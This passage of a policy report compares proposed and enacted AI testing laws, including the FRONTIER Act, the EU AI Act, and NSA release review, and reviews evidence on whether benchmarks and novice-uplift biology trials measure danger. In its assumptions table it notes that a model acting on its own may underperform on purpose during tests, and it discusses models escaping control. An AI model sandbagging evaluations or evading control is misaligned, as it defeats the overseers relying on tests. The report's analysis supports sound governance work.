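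Casper and colleagues make a good case for requiring developers to test and report, but they offer much less support for a release gate. A gate limits what a developer may do after a bad result, so it counts as substantive regulation under their definition, and they accept that weak science may justify delaying such regulation.

Casper and colleagues answer two objections. The first is about cost. They reply that process rules are much less burdensome than substantive ones, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already promised to do the most burdensome things on the list. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that companies underinvest in testing. If the leading developers would do the work anyway, the law would mainly require them to show it to outsiders and to keep doing it when it became inconvenient. The second objection is that reporting duties lead to harsher rules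 later. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the reports persuaded policymakers to act, which people who ask for evidence-based policy should want.

### Making developers defend the test

Weak tests can also be a reason for a stricter rule. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that a developer who cites a test as proof of safety should have to state every assumption behind that claim and defend each one to outside experts. They list ten assumptions, three about existing models and seven about forecasts. To make these forecasts, testers look for precursor abilities, which they expect to appear before the dangerous ones, so that developers can stop in time.

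| Assumption | What the developer must show | Could anyone show it in 2024? |
|---|---|---|
| **Existing models** | | |
| Complete threat modelling | Testers considered every way the model could cause harm | Perhaps for human misuse; much harder if the AI acts on its own and finds routes nobody thought of |
| Valid proxy tasks | A model that fails the test task can't do the dangerous one | Perhaps for misuse, with enough expert knowledge; unclear for AI acting on its own |
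| Adequate elicitation | Testers brought out the model's abilities | Perhaps for misuse, if testers get more access than users; unclear for AI acting on its own, which may underperform on purpose |
| **Future models** | | |
| Complete coverage of future threats | Testers considered what the next models might make possible | Not yet for misuse; not feasible for AI acting on its own |
| Valid precursor tests | The test tasks measure the precursor abilities | Same difficulties as for existing models |
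| Necessary precursors | The dangerous ability can't appear without the precursor | Not rigorously |
| Adequate elicitation of precursors | Testers would notice a precursor if the model had it | Same difficulties as for existing models |
| A sufficient gap | Enough extra training computation separates the precursor from the danger for testers to catch it | No; both might appear together |
| Complete tracking of inputs | Testers know of every change in computation, data and methods that adds ability | Perhaps, if developers must report honestly |
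| Accurate forecasts | Predictions from test results come true | No track record yet |

Suppose that volunteers with the model did no better than those without it in the invented hospital study. The developer may report that result, but it may not conclude that the model is safe to release until it has defended the first three assumptions. For instance, it has to argue that someone who can't reach a file on the mock network couldn't lock a hospital's records another way, such as by tricking an employee into giving up a password.

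Barnett and Thiergart would let a regulator halt development, and some releases, if a test reveals too high a chance of danger, or if a developer fails to list the assumptions behind its tests or to convince reviewers that they hold. For high-risk systems, they want the assumptions to hold "with very high probability". They still want developers to run tests whose assumptions nobody can justify, because the results are informative, but developers could not use those results to argue that a system is safe.

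If a developer can proceed only by convincing sceptical experts, it has a reason to pay for better-supported tests and for research into what makes a test valid. Under a plain duty to test, it could choose the cheapest test that satisfies the law.

The drawback is that a law applying the rule literally to AI systems that act on their own would halt high-risk development until researchers learned how to justify several of the assumptions about those systems. By the standards in the table, nobody knew how in 2024. A government unwilling to go that far could limit the rule to human misuse of existing models, where Barnett and Thiergart think the assumptions may be justifiable. It would still need qualified reviewers and would have to decide what probability counts as very high. Relying on reviewers would let the government avoid writing a pass mark into law, but the reviewers would need a great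 deal of discretion.

### What a release gate would look like

The nearest thing to a release gate before the US Congress is the American AI Security Act. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it on 10 November 2026. MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology, describes how it would work:

1. The Commerce Department, together with the Defense Department, the National Security Agency (NSA) and other officials, writes rules for the models that the Act covers.
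2. Before first releasing such a model, or releasing a substantially modified one, the developer gives the NSA access to it, along with information about its training, safety tests and planned release.
3. The NSA has 30 days to look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone build chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It may extend the review by another 30 days.
4. The developer may generally release the model only if it carries out the NSA's recommendations.
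5. If the government fails to finish the review in time, the developer may release the model anyway.

As described, the gate depends on recommendations rather than a fixed score. The NSA could ask for stronger safeguards against one kind of request without rejecting the whole model, so the Act avoids some of the problems with pass marks, but it relies heavily on the NSA's judgement.

Gottheimer supports a mandate because he thinks the President's voluntary framework, though a step in the right direction, "lacks real teeth" (*Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order*, 2026). He also thinks private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review.

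OpenAI, which had once told NTIA that voluntary commitments should suffice for testing before release, proposed compulsory testing in June 2026. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would require the most capable models to undergo a CAISI evaluation before public release, but only once CAISI had enough expertise and staff. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release, and the developer would have to publish the findings and say how it had responded. As in the Act, a developer could release its model without penalty if the government missed the deadline. OpenAI says in *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* that federal testing would help prevent harm, instead of relying mainly on accountability afterwards.

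Khan objects that such a requirement binds developers only to the extent that the tester has the staff to run the tests. Without the power to block a release, she argues, the evaluation amounts to a well-funded team of government testers whose findings the developer must disclose. That may be enough for most risks, but publishing a warning doesn't stop a release, and damages paid afterward can't undo a catastrophe. Because of the deadline, even this requirement lapses when CAISI is busiest. Khan would either match CAISI's funding to the number of models it must test or delay a release for a limited time when CAISI misses the deadline.

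The NSA would have more power than CAISI, since developers would generally have to follow its recommendations, and the Act already includes one extension. But the objection about deadlines still applies. Suppose the NSA has two review teams and every review takes the full 60 days. Together, the teams would finish about twelve reviews a year. If five developers each submit four new or substantially modified models a year, they may release eight of the twenty with no finished review. Two more teams would be enough to review them all, if the NSA could hire them. Khan expects expert staff, whom industry can pay more, to be the scarcest resource in this work.

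A rule that held models back until reviewers finished would delay harmless models as well as dangerous ones, and an agency could stop a release by doing nothing. Anthropic sets out a middle option, in which an agency could prohibit a developer from releasing further covered models if the outside evaluator had too little time or access to do the job properly. To limit abuse, a legislature could require the agency to seek the order in court. The developer would then be penalised for an inadequate test, whereas under the Act it benefits from an unfinished review.

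Lawmakers have proposed funding for the tester, though it is not yet tied to a duty of this kind. The draft Great American AI Act, a bipartisan House proposal, would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Under the draft, CAISI would evaluate systems and write voluntary guidelines. In early December 2026, lawmakers still had no clear consensus on which ideas should go into a final bill, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

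Khan also objects to the order of events. OpenAI wants Congress to override state laws on the same risks once the federal system is in place, but that system depends on test methods that don't exist yet. Even for cyberattacks and weapons, she writes, there is no agreed way to evaluate a model's ability. If Congress overrode the state laws before those methods existed, it would remove rules already in force, such as California's SB 53, with no working replacement. OpenAI also wants CAISI to develop some of the hardest methods with the developers. Khan warns that whoever defines how danger is measured decides much of what the law means in practice.

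### Which premises evidence can settle

Part of the dispute is about values. A legislature has to decide how many harmless models it would delay to stop a dangerous one, and who should bear the burden of proof. But the case for acting now also rests on claims about how companies, testers and models behave, and these could turn out to be false.

- *Developers test too little when nobody makes them.* Outside testers could examine models that developers have already tested. If they rarely found a serious danger that the developer had missed, the premise would look weak.
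- *A mandate makes tests better, and not just more numerous.* A duty that companies can satisfy with lenient evaluators would create demand for lenience. The record of mandates in other industries is the best available evidence on this.
- *Compulsory records are candid.* Investigators could compare the reports that a company filed before an incident with what its staff knew at the time. Lawyers who now advise engineers not to write things down might simply learn to write reports that reveal little.
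- *The government can hire enough capable testers.* The first years of any mandate would show how many reviews finished before the deadline, and whether their findings changed what developers did.
- *Dangerous abilities give warning.* Researchers can check across generations of models whether the precursors appear first, and how long before. This evidence accumulates slowly, and Barnett and Thiergart point out that there may not be many generations left before models become dangerous.

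## The case for requiring testing without fixing the test or the score

A legislature can require developers to test their models without deciding which tests they run or what score they need. On this intermediate view, the law should now require developers to test for serious risks, report the results, and let an outside auditor check the work. The method and the pass mark would come from standards that regulators or auditors can revise. Its supporters agree with the sceptics that today's tests can't support a fixed pass mark, but they don't trust developers to test and report on their own.

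Gillian Hadfield, a professor of AI governance at Johns Hopkins University, argues that testing should be required because the tests are weak. In *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (Washington Examiner, 2026), she writes that Congress should license private evaluators rather than simply pay CAISI to run the tests, because "the tests don't exist yet". Testers can learn a lot by attacking a model, she writes, but they can't tell when they have tested enough to call it safe. Small groups such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce do the best independent work, with whatever access they can negotiate. Hadfield expects a market created by mandatory testing to bring in the investment and talent that the science lacks. She helped devise the licensing scheme she recommends, so she has a stake in it.

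Casper and colleagues classify a duty to test, report and accept an audit as process regulation, which they would adopt early, even while the science is weak.

### Wording that moves with the field

The simplest way for a law to leave the testing method open is to specify only how good the method must be. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act does this by requiring protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. A protocol that satisfies the Act one year may fall short two years later because researchers have found a better one, and the European Parliament doesn't have to vote on the change. But developers have to guess what the regulator will count as the state of the art, and they may learn only after release that they guessed wrong.

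The main American bill built on this view, the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), uses weaker wording. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, wrote the July 2026 House bill with Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It would require large developers to publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they incorporate "widely-accepted" approaches and best practices.

The two phrases can lead to different duties. Suppose two laboratories start running uplift studies on versions of their models that don't refuse requests, and no other developer follows. Their method may already be the state of the art, but it isn't widely accepted. Under the American wording, developers could hold the standard back by being slow to adopt better tests.

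### Codes and rules that officials can revise

A vague phrase needs a more detailed document alongside it. In the EU, that document is the voluntary Code of Practice, which lists the risks signatories must consider, including major accidents and loss of control over a model.

Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* that the Code carries less legal weight than its detail suggests. The regulator must presume that a provider complies with the law if it follows a harmonised standard, a technical standard published in the EU's Official Journal. The Code gives no such presumption, and nobody has yet produced a harmonised standard for general-purpose models. The EU has also removed the Commission's power to extend a code to every provider. The Code, the most detailed part of the European system, therefore binds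 only the companies that signed it. Companies that didn't sign still have the Article 55 duty, but they have to persuade the regulator in some other way that they comply.

The FRONTIER Act would put the details in binding regulations. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would have 180 days after enactment to set minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks, and would have to review them at least once a year. The Under Secretary could tighten the requirements without developers' consent, after giving the public a chance to comment.

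### Licensed auditors who propose their own methods

The FRONTIER Act leaves much of the choice of method to private bodies called independent verification organisations, which this report will call verifiers. The scheme would work like this:

1. A would-be verifier submits a plan that sets out its benchmarks, metrics and methods, and explains how it will keep them up to date as models change. It must also show that it is independent of the AI industry.
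2. The Under Secretary grants a licence only after finding every part of the plan adequate.
3. Each very large developer hires a licensed verifier and gives it access to staff, systems and unredacted records. "Very large" means more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending on AI development over three years.
4. The verifier judges whether the developer's safety framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level. It reports to the developer and the Under Secretary at least every six months and recommends corrections.
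5. The Under Secretary must revoke the licence if new technology makes the verifier's methods obsolete. The verifier also loses its licence if models it approved turn out to fall short, unless it had reported the problem and the developer ignored sound advice.

Smaller developers that still count as "large", with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over the same period, would not need a verifier. Each year they would hire an auditor to check whether they had followed their own framework, and the auditor's pay could not depend on its findings.

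The duty to hire a verifier starts a year after the Under Secretary licenses the first verifier able to take clients. If the licensing rules take the full 180 days, the duty starts at least 18 months after the Act becomes law. The delay means developers don't have to hire a verifier before a qualified one is available. But the bill sets no deadline for granting the first licence, so if no applicant qualifies, the duty never starts.

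### Powers that depend on imminent harm

These proposals give the government an emergency power instead of setting a pass mark. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's release, its use inside the company, or its development if a catastrophic risk is present or impending. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve help with a weapon, certain crimes that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping control.

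The Secretary could serve a provisional order based on a preliminary judgement, normally after giving the developer a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent. The developer would have 10 days from service to request a hearing, and the Secretary would then have 30 days to hold it and decide. The provisional order would lapse 45 days after service, so if both sides used all their time, the Secretary would have five days left to issue a final order. A final order would require a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk and would last 90 days. The Secretary could renew it only by making a new finding on the facts at that time.

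No particular test triggers this power. The department must apply any relevant assessment methods the Secretary has published before making the finding, but if there are none, it can proceed without a technical assessment. The bill therefore gives the department a reason not to publish its methods, although publishing them would help the science and make the orders easier to check.

Anthropic's draft bill, which it shared privately with members of Congress, would make intervention harder. According to *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, only the Commerce Department could act, and only by persuading a federal judge in Washington to halt the model. The casualty and damage figures match those in the FRONTIER Act, but the risk must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Requiring a ruling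 first would avoid the FRONTIER Act's risk that a mistaken order could keep a harmless model off the market for weeks before any judge reviewed it, but it would also leave a dangerous model available until the judge ruled.

Both proposals respond to a real gap. Shortly before Hadfield wrote her article in June 2026, the federal government ordered Anthropic to cut off access to its Fable 5 model days after launch. Anthropic disputed the danger, and Hadfield complains that the country had no neutral way to settle the question. Under the FRONTIER Act, no federal official, including the President, could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk except through the Act's emergency orders.

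The definition leaves out some serious harms. In the invented hospital example, a model might help 300 novices attack 300 small hospitals. The total damage could be enormous, but the FRONTIER Act's threshold applies to single incidents, and each attack might fall below it. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison of California's SB 53 with the EU's AI Act, which found that neither law has a way to add up related incidents that are too small to count individually.

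### Review dates and expiry dates

A review date obliges an official to reconsider a rule, and an expiry date ends the rule unless somebody renews it. The FRONTIER Act uses expiry for emergency orders and review for most other things. Every two years, for example, the Under Secretary must reconsider the amounts of computation, revenue and spending that bring a developer under the law, but may only raise them. If developers learned to build dangerous models with less computation, Congress would have to change the law to lower the computation threshold.

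Expiry dates matter most for the part of these bills that overrides state law. The Great American AI Act, Obernolte and Trahan's June draft, would have blocked state rules for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Congress would then have had to decide whether the federal system had worked well enough to extend the block. The July bill narrows the override to state rules on disclosing, auditing and reporting catastrophic risks, but sets no end date.

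### What the laws and drafts require

The table compares passed laws with proposals at different stages. The state laws have the fewest outside checks. Hadfield describes them as requiring developers to publish a safety framework and disclose how they handle catastrophic risks. She thinks this leaves developers to assess their own work.

| Law or proposal | What must be tested | Who judges | What follows from a bad result |
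|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice | The most capable general-purpose models, using state-of-the-art methods | The provider; the AI Office can check after release | Supervision and possible fines; the Code tells signatories not to proceed in some cases of possible loss of control |
| South Korea's framework act, including Article 30 | Risks to infrastructure, public health, rights and financial stability, under the act's assessment duties | AI businesses carry the duty; the national safety institute can't enforce it | No enforceable follow-up, according to Schwab and colleagues |
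| California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315 | Catastrophic risks, under a framework that the developer writes | Mainly the developer | Mainly disclosure |
| FRONTIER Act | Catastrophic risks, using methods that developers and verifiers choose | The developer, an annual auditor and, for very large developers, a licensed verifier | Recommended corrections; suspension only if catastrophic risk is imminent |
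| Reported redraft of the FRONTIER Act | The same, plus audits of AI systems that help to build new ones | No change reported | No change reported |
| SAFE AI Act outline | Serious risks from frontier models, under compulsory safety frameworks | Outside reviewers and the government | Penalties for breaking the rules; emergency power to stop a model |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Serious risks from the largest developers' models | Outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | A report within 72 hours if the risk is imminent; a judge may halt the model |

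Two of the proposals were still unfinished at the end of 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act. Her version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, require more incident reports, and add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, but Trahan may not need his support, since Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November.

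The Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Act (SAFE AI Act) existed only as an outline, which two Democrats and a Republican published on 19 November. Sara Jacobs, one of the Democrats, describes it as a floor that states could build on and promises that it will adapt as the technology changes (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The announcement doesn't explain who would revise the tests or how often.

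### How rare a binding duty is

Few governments have made testing a legal duty while leaving the method open. Schwab and colleagues reviewed the AI rules of twenty jurisdictions that have no frontier developer, including the EU, the UK, Japan, India, Brazil and Kenya. The survey excludes the United States and China. By the end of July 2026 they had found 136 provisions about evaluating or verifying general-purpose AI, in sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions. Only six of the provisions were in binding law.

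Only four of those six require someone to carry out an evaluation. Two of the four, Article 55 in the EU and Article 30 in South Korea, apply to the company that built the model. The third concerns checks that the EU's AI Office performs itself, and the fourth requires Brazilian courts to audit the impact assessments for the AI they use.

South Korea may not belong on the list. Schwab and colleagues count Article 30 among the duties on model builders in their discussion of evaluation, but they write in their summary that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on a model developer. The confusion may come from the Korean act's term "AI business operator", which covers both companies that build models and companies that only use them.

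Most of the other provisions are guidance, strategies or bills that have not passed. Ninety of the 136 allow or require developers and users to assess themselves, and thirty allow for assessment by an independent third party. The UK's AI Security Institute tests only the frontier models that companies choose to submit. Japan makes testing a condition of selling generative AI to the government. Singapore publishes detailed testing methods but does not require anyone to use them. Bills in Chile, Brazil, Nigeria and Kenya would impose binding duties on developers, but none has passed.

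Schwab and colleagues also looked for bodies that could act on a bad result. Eleven of the jurisdictions have an evaluation body, but only the EU's AI Office has enforcement powers. Supporters of the intermediate view can therefore cite only one clear case of a binding duty with an open method, and its detailed rules are still voluntary.

### Whether the duty has any content

Critics who want stricter law object that a duty to test requires very little if the law doesn't specify a test or a score. A safety group quoted in Roll Call similarly complained that the June draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

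The invented hospital study shows how this could happen. The model raised novices' success by 20 points. Suppose that the attack it might enable is large enough to count as catastrophic, and that the developer is "large" but not "very large". Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer sets its own risk thresholds in its framework. If it chose 30 points, it can publish the result, explain that it is below the threshold, and release the model. The auditor then checks whether the developer followed its framework, which it did. Unless the Under Secretary's minimum requirements forbid a threshold that high, the developer has complied with the law.

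A very large developer would face more resistance, because its verifier can object to the threshold itself. The developer has 14 days to respond to the verifier's report, and the verifier then has a week to judge the response. Within 30 days of the report, the developer must send the Under Secretary a summary that includes the verifier's opinion, and publish the report with sensitive details removed. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million a day from a developer that withholds records, skips these steps or misrepresents what it has done.

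The bill sets no penalty for reading the advice and rejecting it. The Under Secretary's regulations must address when corrective action becomes compulsory, and much of the scheme's force would depend on their wording. The verifier also does not have to report before a release. Its reports are due every six months, so a developer could release a model between reports. However, the verifier must file an extra report within a week of concluding that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds.

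These gaps weaken the scheme as a barrier to release, but it would still open developers' choices to scrutiny. A developer that set its threshold at 30 points would have to publish it, and its competitors would have to publish theirs. A regulator or journalist could then ask why one company tolerates twice as much help to attackers as another. That comparison would work only if the companies measured the same thing, which they might not do if each chose its own test.

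### The auditor's judgement

People who want to wait object instead that if nobody knows how to tell whether a model is safe, hiring an auditor to decide only hides the problem. Khan extends her criticism of OpenAI's federal plan to the plan's third-party audits and comparable public reports, which rely on the same missing methods.

The FRONTIER Act shows how much the auditor would have to decide. It defines acceptable risk as the level at which a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account how likely and how large each is. Put as a formula, with $B$ for the expected benefit, $p$ for the probability of a catastrophe and $H$ for its cost, the model is acceptable if

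$$B > p\,H.$$

If a model's benefit were $3 billion and a catastrophe would cost $100 billion, the model would be acceptable if the probability of catastrophe were below 3%. Verifiers who estimated 2% and 4% would therefore reach opposite decisions, and no existing test can distinguish between those estimates. The verifiers would also have to agree on the benefit. In the June draft that Hadfield supported, CAISI would have set the level of acceptable risk together with the White House science office, security agencies and outside experts. The July bill puts this definition of acceptable risk in the statute and leaves verifiers to apply it, subject to minimum requirements that the Under Secretary writes.

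Hadfield compares verification to a crash test, but AI lacks the theory that, as Stanovsky and colleagues point out, makes crash tests informative. An audit by an experienced team is closer to a medical opinion, because it can be well informed and still differ from another team's audit.

The verifiers' incentives could add to the disagreement. The bill doesn't stop a developer from replacing a strict verifier with a more lenient one, as long as both have licences. But the threat of losing a licence gives verifiers a reason to be strict, since one that reports every possible weakness has a defence if a model later causes harm. Lawsuits would add little pressure, because the bill protects licensed verifiers from claims over a catastrophe, except for deliberate misconduct that causes death or serious injury.

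Supporters can reply that officials, judges and company executives already make these judgements, usually in private and without a stated method. A verifier would have to write down its method, submit it for approval and describe in each report what limited its work. The Under Secretary could also order a new assessment to check whether a finding can be reproduced. If this happened regularly, the government would learn how far two teams' judgements of the same developer differ. The bill doesn't require these checks.

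### What the duty would replace

The case for a flexible federal duty also depends on which laws it displaces. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the kind of state laws the FRONTIER Act is meant to override. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls the June draft the best federal proposal on frontier AI safety so far, but judges it harmful on balance as written because it would override so many state laws.

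The July override is narrower, but it could still leave the gap Khan warned about. A state rule on outside audits would become unenforceable when the Act took effect, while the federal duty to hire a verifier would not start for at least another year and a half. Trahan's reported redraft and the SAFE AI Act outline would avoid much of this loss by letting states go further. Developers would then face several sets of rules, but regulators could compare the methods different states tried.

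Anthropic's position has moved beyond the intermediate view. Its draft bill, which Baker Botts described on 5 November, would let the government halt a model only when disaster was near. On 30 November its chief executive, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed legislation built on five principles, including testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, and speed limits on recursive self-improvement. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that he wants the government to be able to block models that independent tests find unsafe, and companies to meet compulsory safety thresholds before advancing their models further. That is closer to a 2025 Senate bill, which Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) says would keep an advanced system off the market until it met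 federal safety criteria. Compulsory thresholds would bring back the problem the intermediate view tries to postpone, because somebody would have to choose the number and defend it.

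## Do the tests measure the danger they are used to judge?

A required score is justified only if the test measures the danger that worried the legislature. The tasks may be a poor stand-in for the dangerous ability, a model that scores high may add little to the harm people do, and a model that has the ability may score low. Researchers have studied all three problems since 2025, most thoroughly in biology, where a trial in a real laboratory let them check conclusions drawn from written tests.

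### What the tasks cover

*Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) describes an analysis that compared 194,955 benchmark questions with the abilities that matter under the EU's AI Act. Of the relevant coverage, 61.6% concerned a model's tendency to make things up and 31.2% concerned how reliably it performs. No question dealt with evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development, which are central to the fear that people could lose control of a model.

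Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice must consider loss of control, a danger that public benchmarks don't cover. They can use private tests instead, but outsiders can't check the questions.

Even benchmarks that cover an ability can have faulty tasks or scoring. Caban cites a preprint on ten popular benchmarks for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks step by step with tools. Seven of the ten had flawed tasks, and seven had flawed methods for judging success. An agent that did nothing passed 38% of one set of airline booking tasks.

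Benchmarks also tend to leave out the people who use the model. Caban cites a review of 84 papers in which 83% of the evaluations covered technical performance and 30% covered human-centred measures. Only 15% covered both, although a law about novices needs both.

Caban argues that such flaws compound. If $V_1$ is the validity of the tasks, $V_2$ that of the simulated users or surroundings and $V_3$ that of the scoring, the validity of the whole test is at most

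$$V_{\text{total}} \leq V_1 \times V_2 \times V_3.$$

A test that loses 30% of its validity at the first stage, 20% at the next and 25% at the last would keep at most $0.7 \times 0.8 \times 0.75 = 0.42$ of it. Caban offers this calculation as a rule of thumb. It is rough because nobody can yet measure all three quantities for any of the benchmarks he examined, and because real errors can cancel out, as when easy tasks raise a score that strict grading lowers.

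Most of these reviews cover benchmarks of general tasks, such as handling retail customers or booking flights, which no legislature would use to detect a weapons risk. The reviews are good evidence that the field often fails to check its own tests, but weaker evidence about whether a particular test of a dangerous ability works. Checking that requires comparing test results with what people do outside the test.

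### Written tests and laboratory work in biology

In early 2025, results on written tests began to suggest that AI could substitute for expert advice in biology. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about troubleshooting laboratory work, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists in their own specialties.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested people as well as models. They gave 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments difficult written and computer tasks, some of which took up to 13 hours. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts without AI on three of the four tests that allowed the comparison.

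The blog post *Novice Uplift?* reports that accuracy rose from about 5% to about 17%. The multiple makes this gain sound larger than it is, because novices with AI still got most answers wrong. The sample was also small, since only ten people answered all the written and multiple-choice questions.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested the question in a laboratory. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with no more than two weeks of hands-on biology experience worked through 39 four-hour sessions in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The study randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and leading models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous answers.

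Participants worked alone on five tasks that together imitate the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. They had to use a pipette accurately, keep human cells alive, assemble pieces of DNA, produce a laboratory virus and measure RNA. For each task they got a goal but no instructions, so they had to find a method and choose materials from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

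Before the trial began, Hong and colleagues chose as their main measure how many people would complete the three central tasks (cell culture, DNA assembly and virus production). Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

The AI users did better on four of the five individual tasks, but chance could explain each difference. The clearest difference was in cell culture, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it. Among people who attended nearly every session, the success rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a statistically significant difference. AI users also finished the cell culture task about six days sooner.

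Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model. It estimated that AI improved results on a typical task by a factor of 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes 1, which would mean no effect, though the model gave about an 85% probability that AI helped. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis before the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

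| | Written and computer tasks | Laboratory trial |
|---|---|---|
| Study | Zhang and colleagues | Hong and colleagues |
| Novices | 57 | 153 |
| Models | o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4 and others | The same generation, with GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 added near the end |
| Success meant | A correct answer | A physical sample that passed inspection |
| Estimated gain from AI | 4.16 times (2.63 to 6.87) | 1.42 times per task (0.74 to 2.62) |

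The two intervals don't overlap, but the gap between them is tiny. The tasks and the people differed, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but a regulator who had seen only the written results would have expected much stronger results in the laboratory. A panel of subject experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) also expected more, forecasting completion rates of 27% with AI and 12% without.

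The trial is weaker evidence of safety than it appears from the headline figures. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, but with the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

How reassuring the result looks also depends on how a law expresses its limit. The AI users did 1.4 percentage points worse, with a rough 95% interval from 9 points worse to 6 points better, so these models would easily pass the 15-point limit in the invented hospital example. If the law instead banned models that double novices' success, a regulator could neither clear nor block them, because the interval for the ratio of success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. Doubling a 6.6% success rate would stay under the 15-point limit, yet it would mean 66 more successes for every 1,000 people who tried, which could be a great many if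 each one could start an outbreak.

### Why the laboratory gain was smaller

Hong and colleagues suggest that the written tests make the models look better than they are because experts write the questions. A novice may also miss a wrong answer that an expert would notice, and may not know what to ask next. Participants may have used the models poorly. Forty per cent of the AI users never uploaded an image for the models to examine. But people who used the AI more did no better at cell culture, so more use alone might not have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

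Many readers concluded that the obstacle was tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people gain only by doing the work. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a reanalysis by the biosecurity group SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, found that the models' frequent wrong advice was another cause.

In the DNA task, participants first had to choose the right pieces and the right method for joining them, which a person can do entirely at a computer. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 AI users who requested materials as having asked for the right pieces. Rodriguez and colleagues read the laboratory notebooks and found that many had asked for several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people used both the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt. Twelve people succeeded, which is 21% of the 56 but 41% of the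 29.

The 41% may overstate novices' practical skills, since people who chose the right pieces may also have been more careful in the laboratory. Still, the finding matters for test design, because an improved written test could have caught the bad advice on a computer task. If poor laboratory technique had caused every failure, no written test could have predicted the result.

*BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) comes closer to measuring the danger by testing whether models can plan complete DNA-assembly experiments. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 30.6% overall and passed 27.0% of the time on tasks that required a full protocol. The models made errors that an experienced biologist would catch by checking the plan, and rarely failed because they lacked basic knowledge. The laboratory outcome is less surprising given these results than given the results on the virology questions.

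The models in the trial are also out of date. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes and handle badly worded requests better, so a new trial might find a larger gain. Nobody had published such a trial by early December 2026.

Such trials are slow to run, according to a researcher who helped run this one and wrote about it for METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models. The trial cost $1.9 million, which is in the range of major biology benchmarks, but it took four people more than a year. Developers typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, and four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. The post proposes running a trial about every six months to check whether the faster benchmarks are still a good guide.

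That would suit a duty to test and report, but it would work poorly for a release gate, because a model could be on sale for months before the next trial began. According to the post, the delay is acceptable only if the developer can tighten safeguards after release and the risk in the meantime is tolerable. Developers can't recall a model's weights once they have published them.

### From laboratory skill to an attack

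A legislature still could not predict from a large laboratory gain how many more attacks to expect. Hong and colleagues supplied the equipment and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain, and simplified some of the tasks. Participants never had to join the steps into one continuous project. However, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) warn in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* against relying on inexperience for protection, because the simplest route to misusing biology needs only basic laboratory skills.

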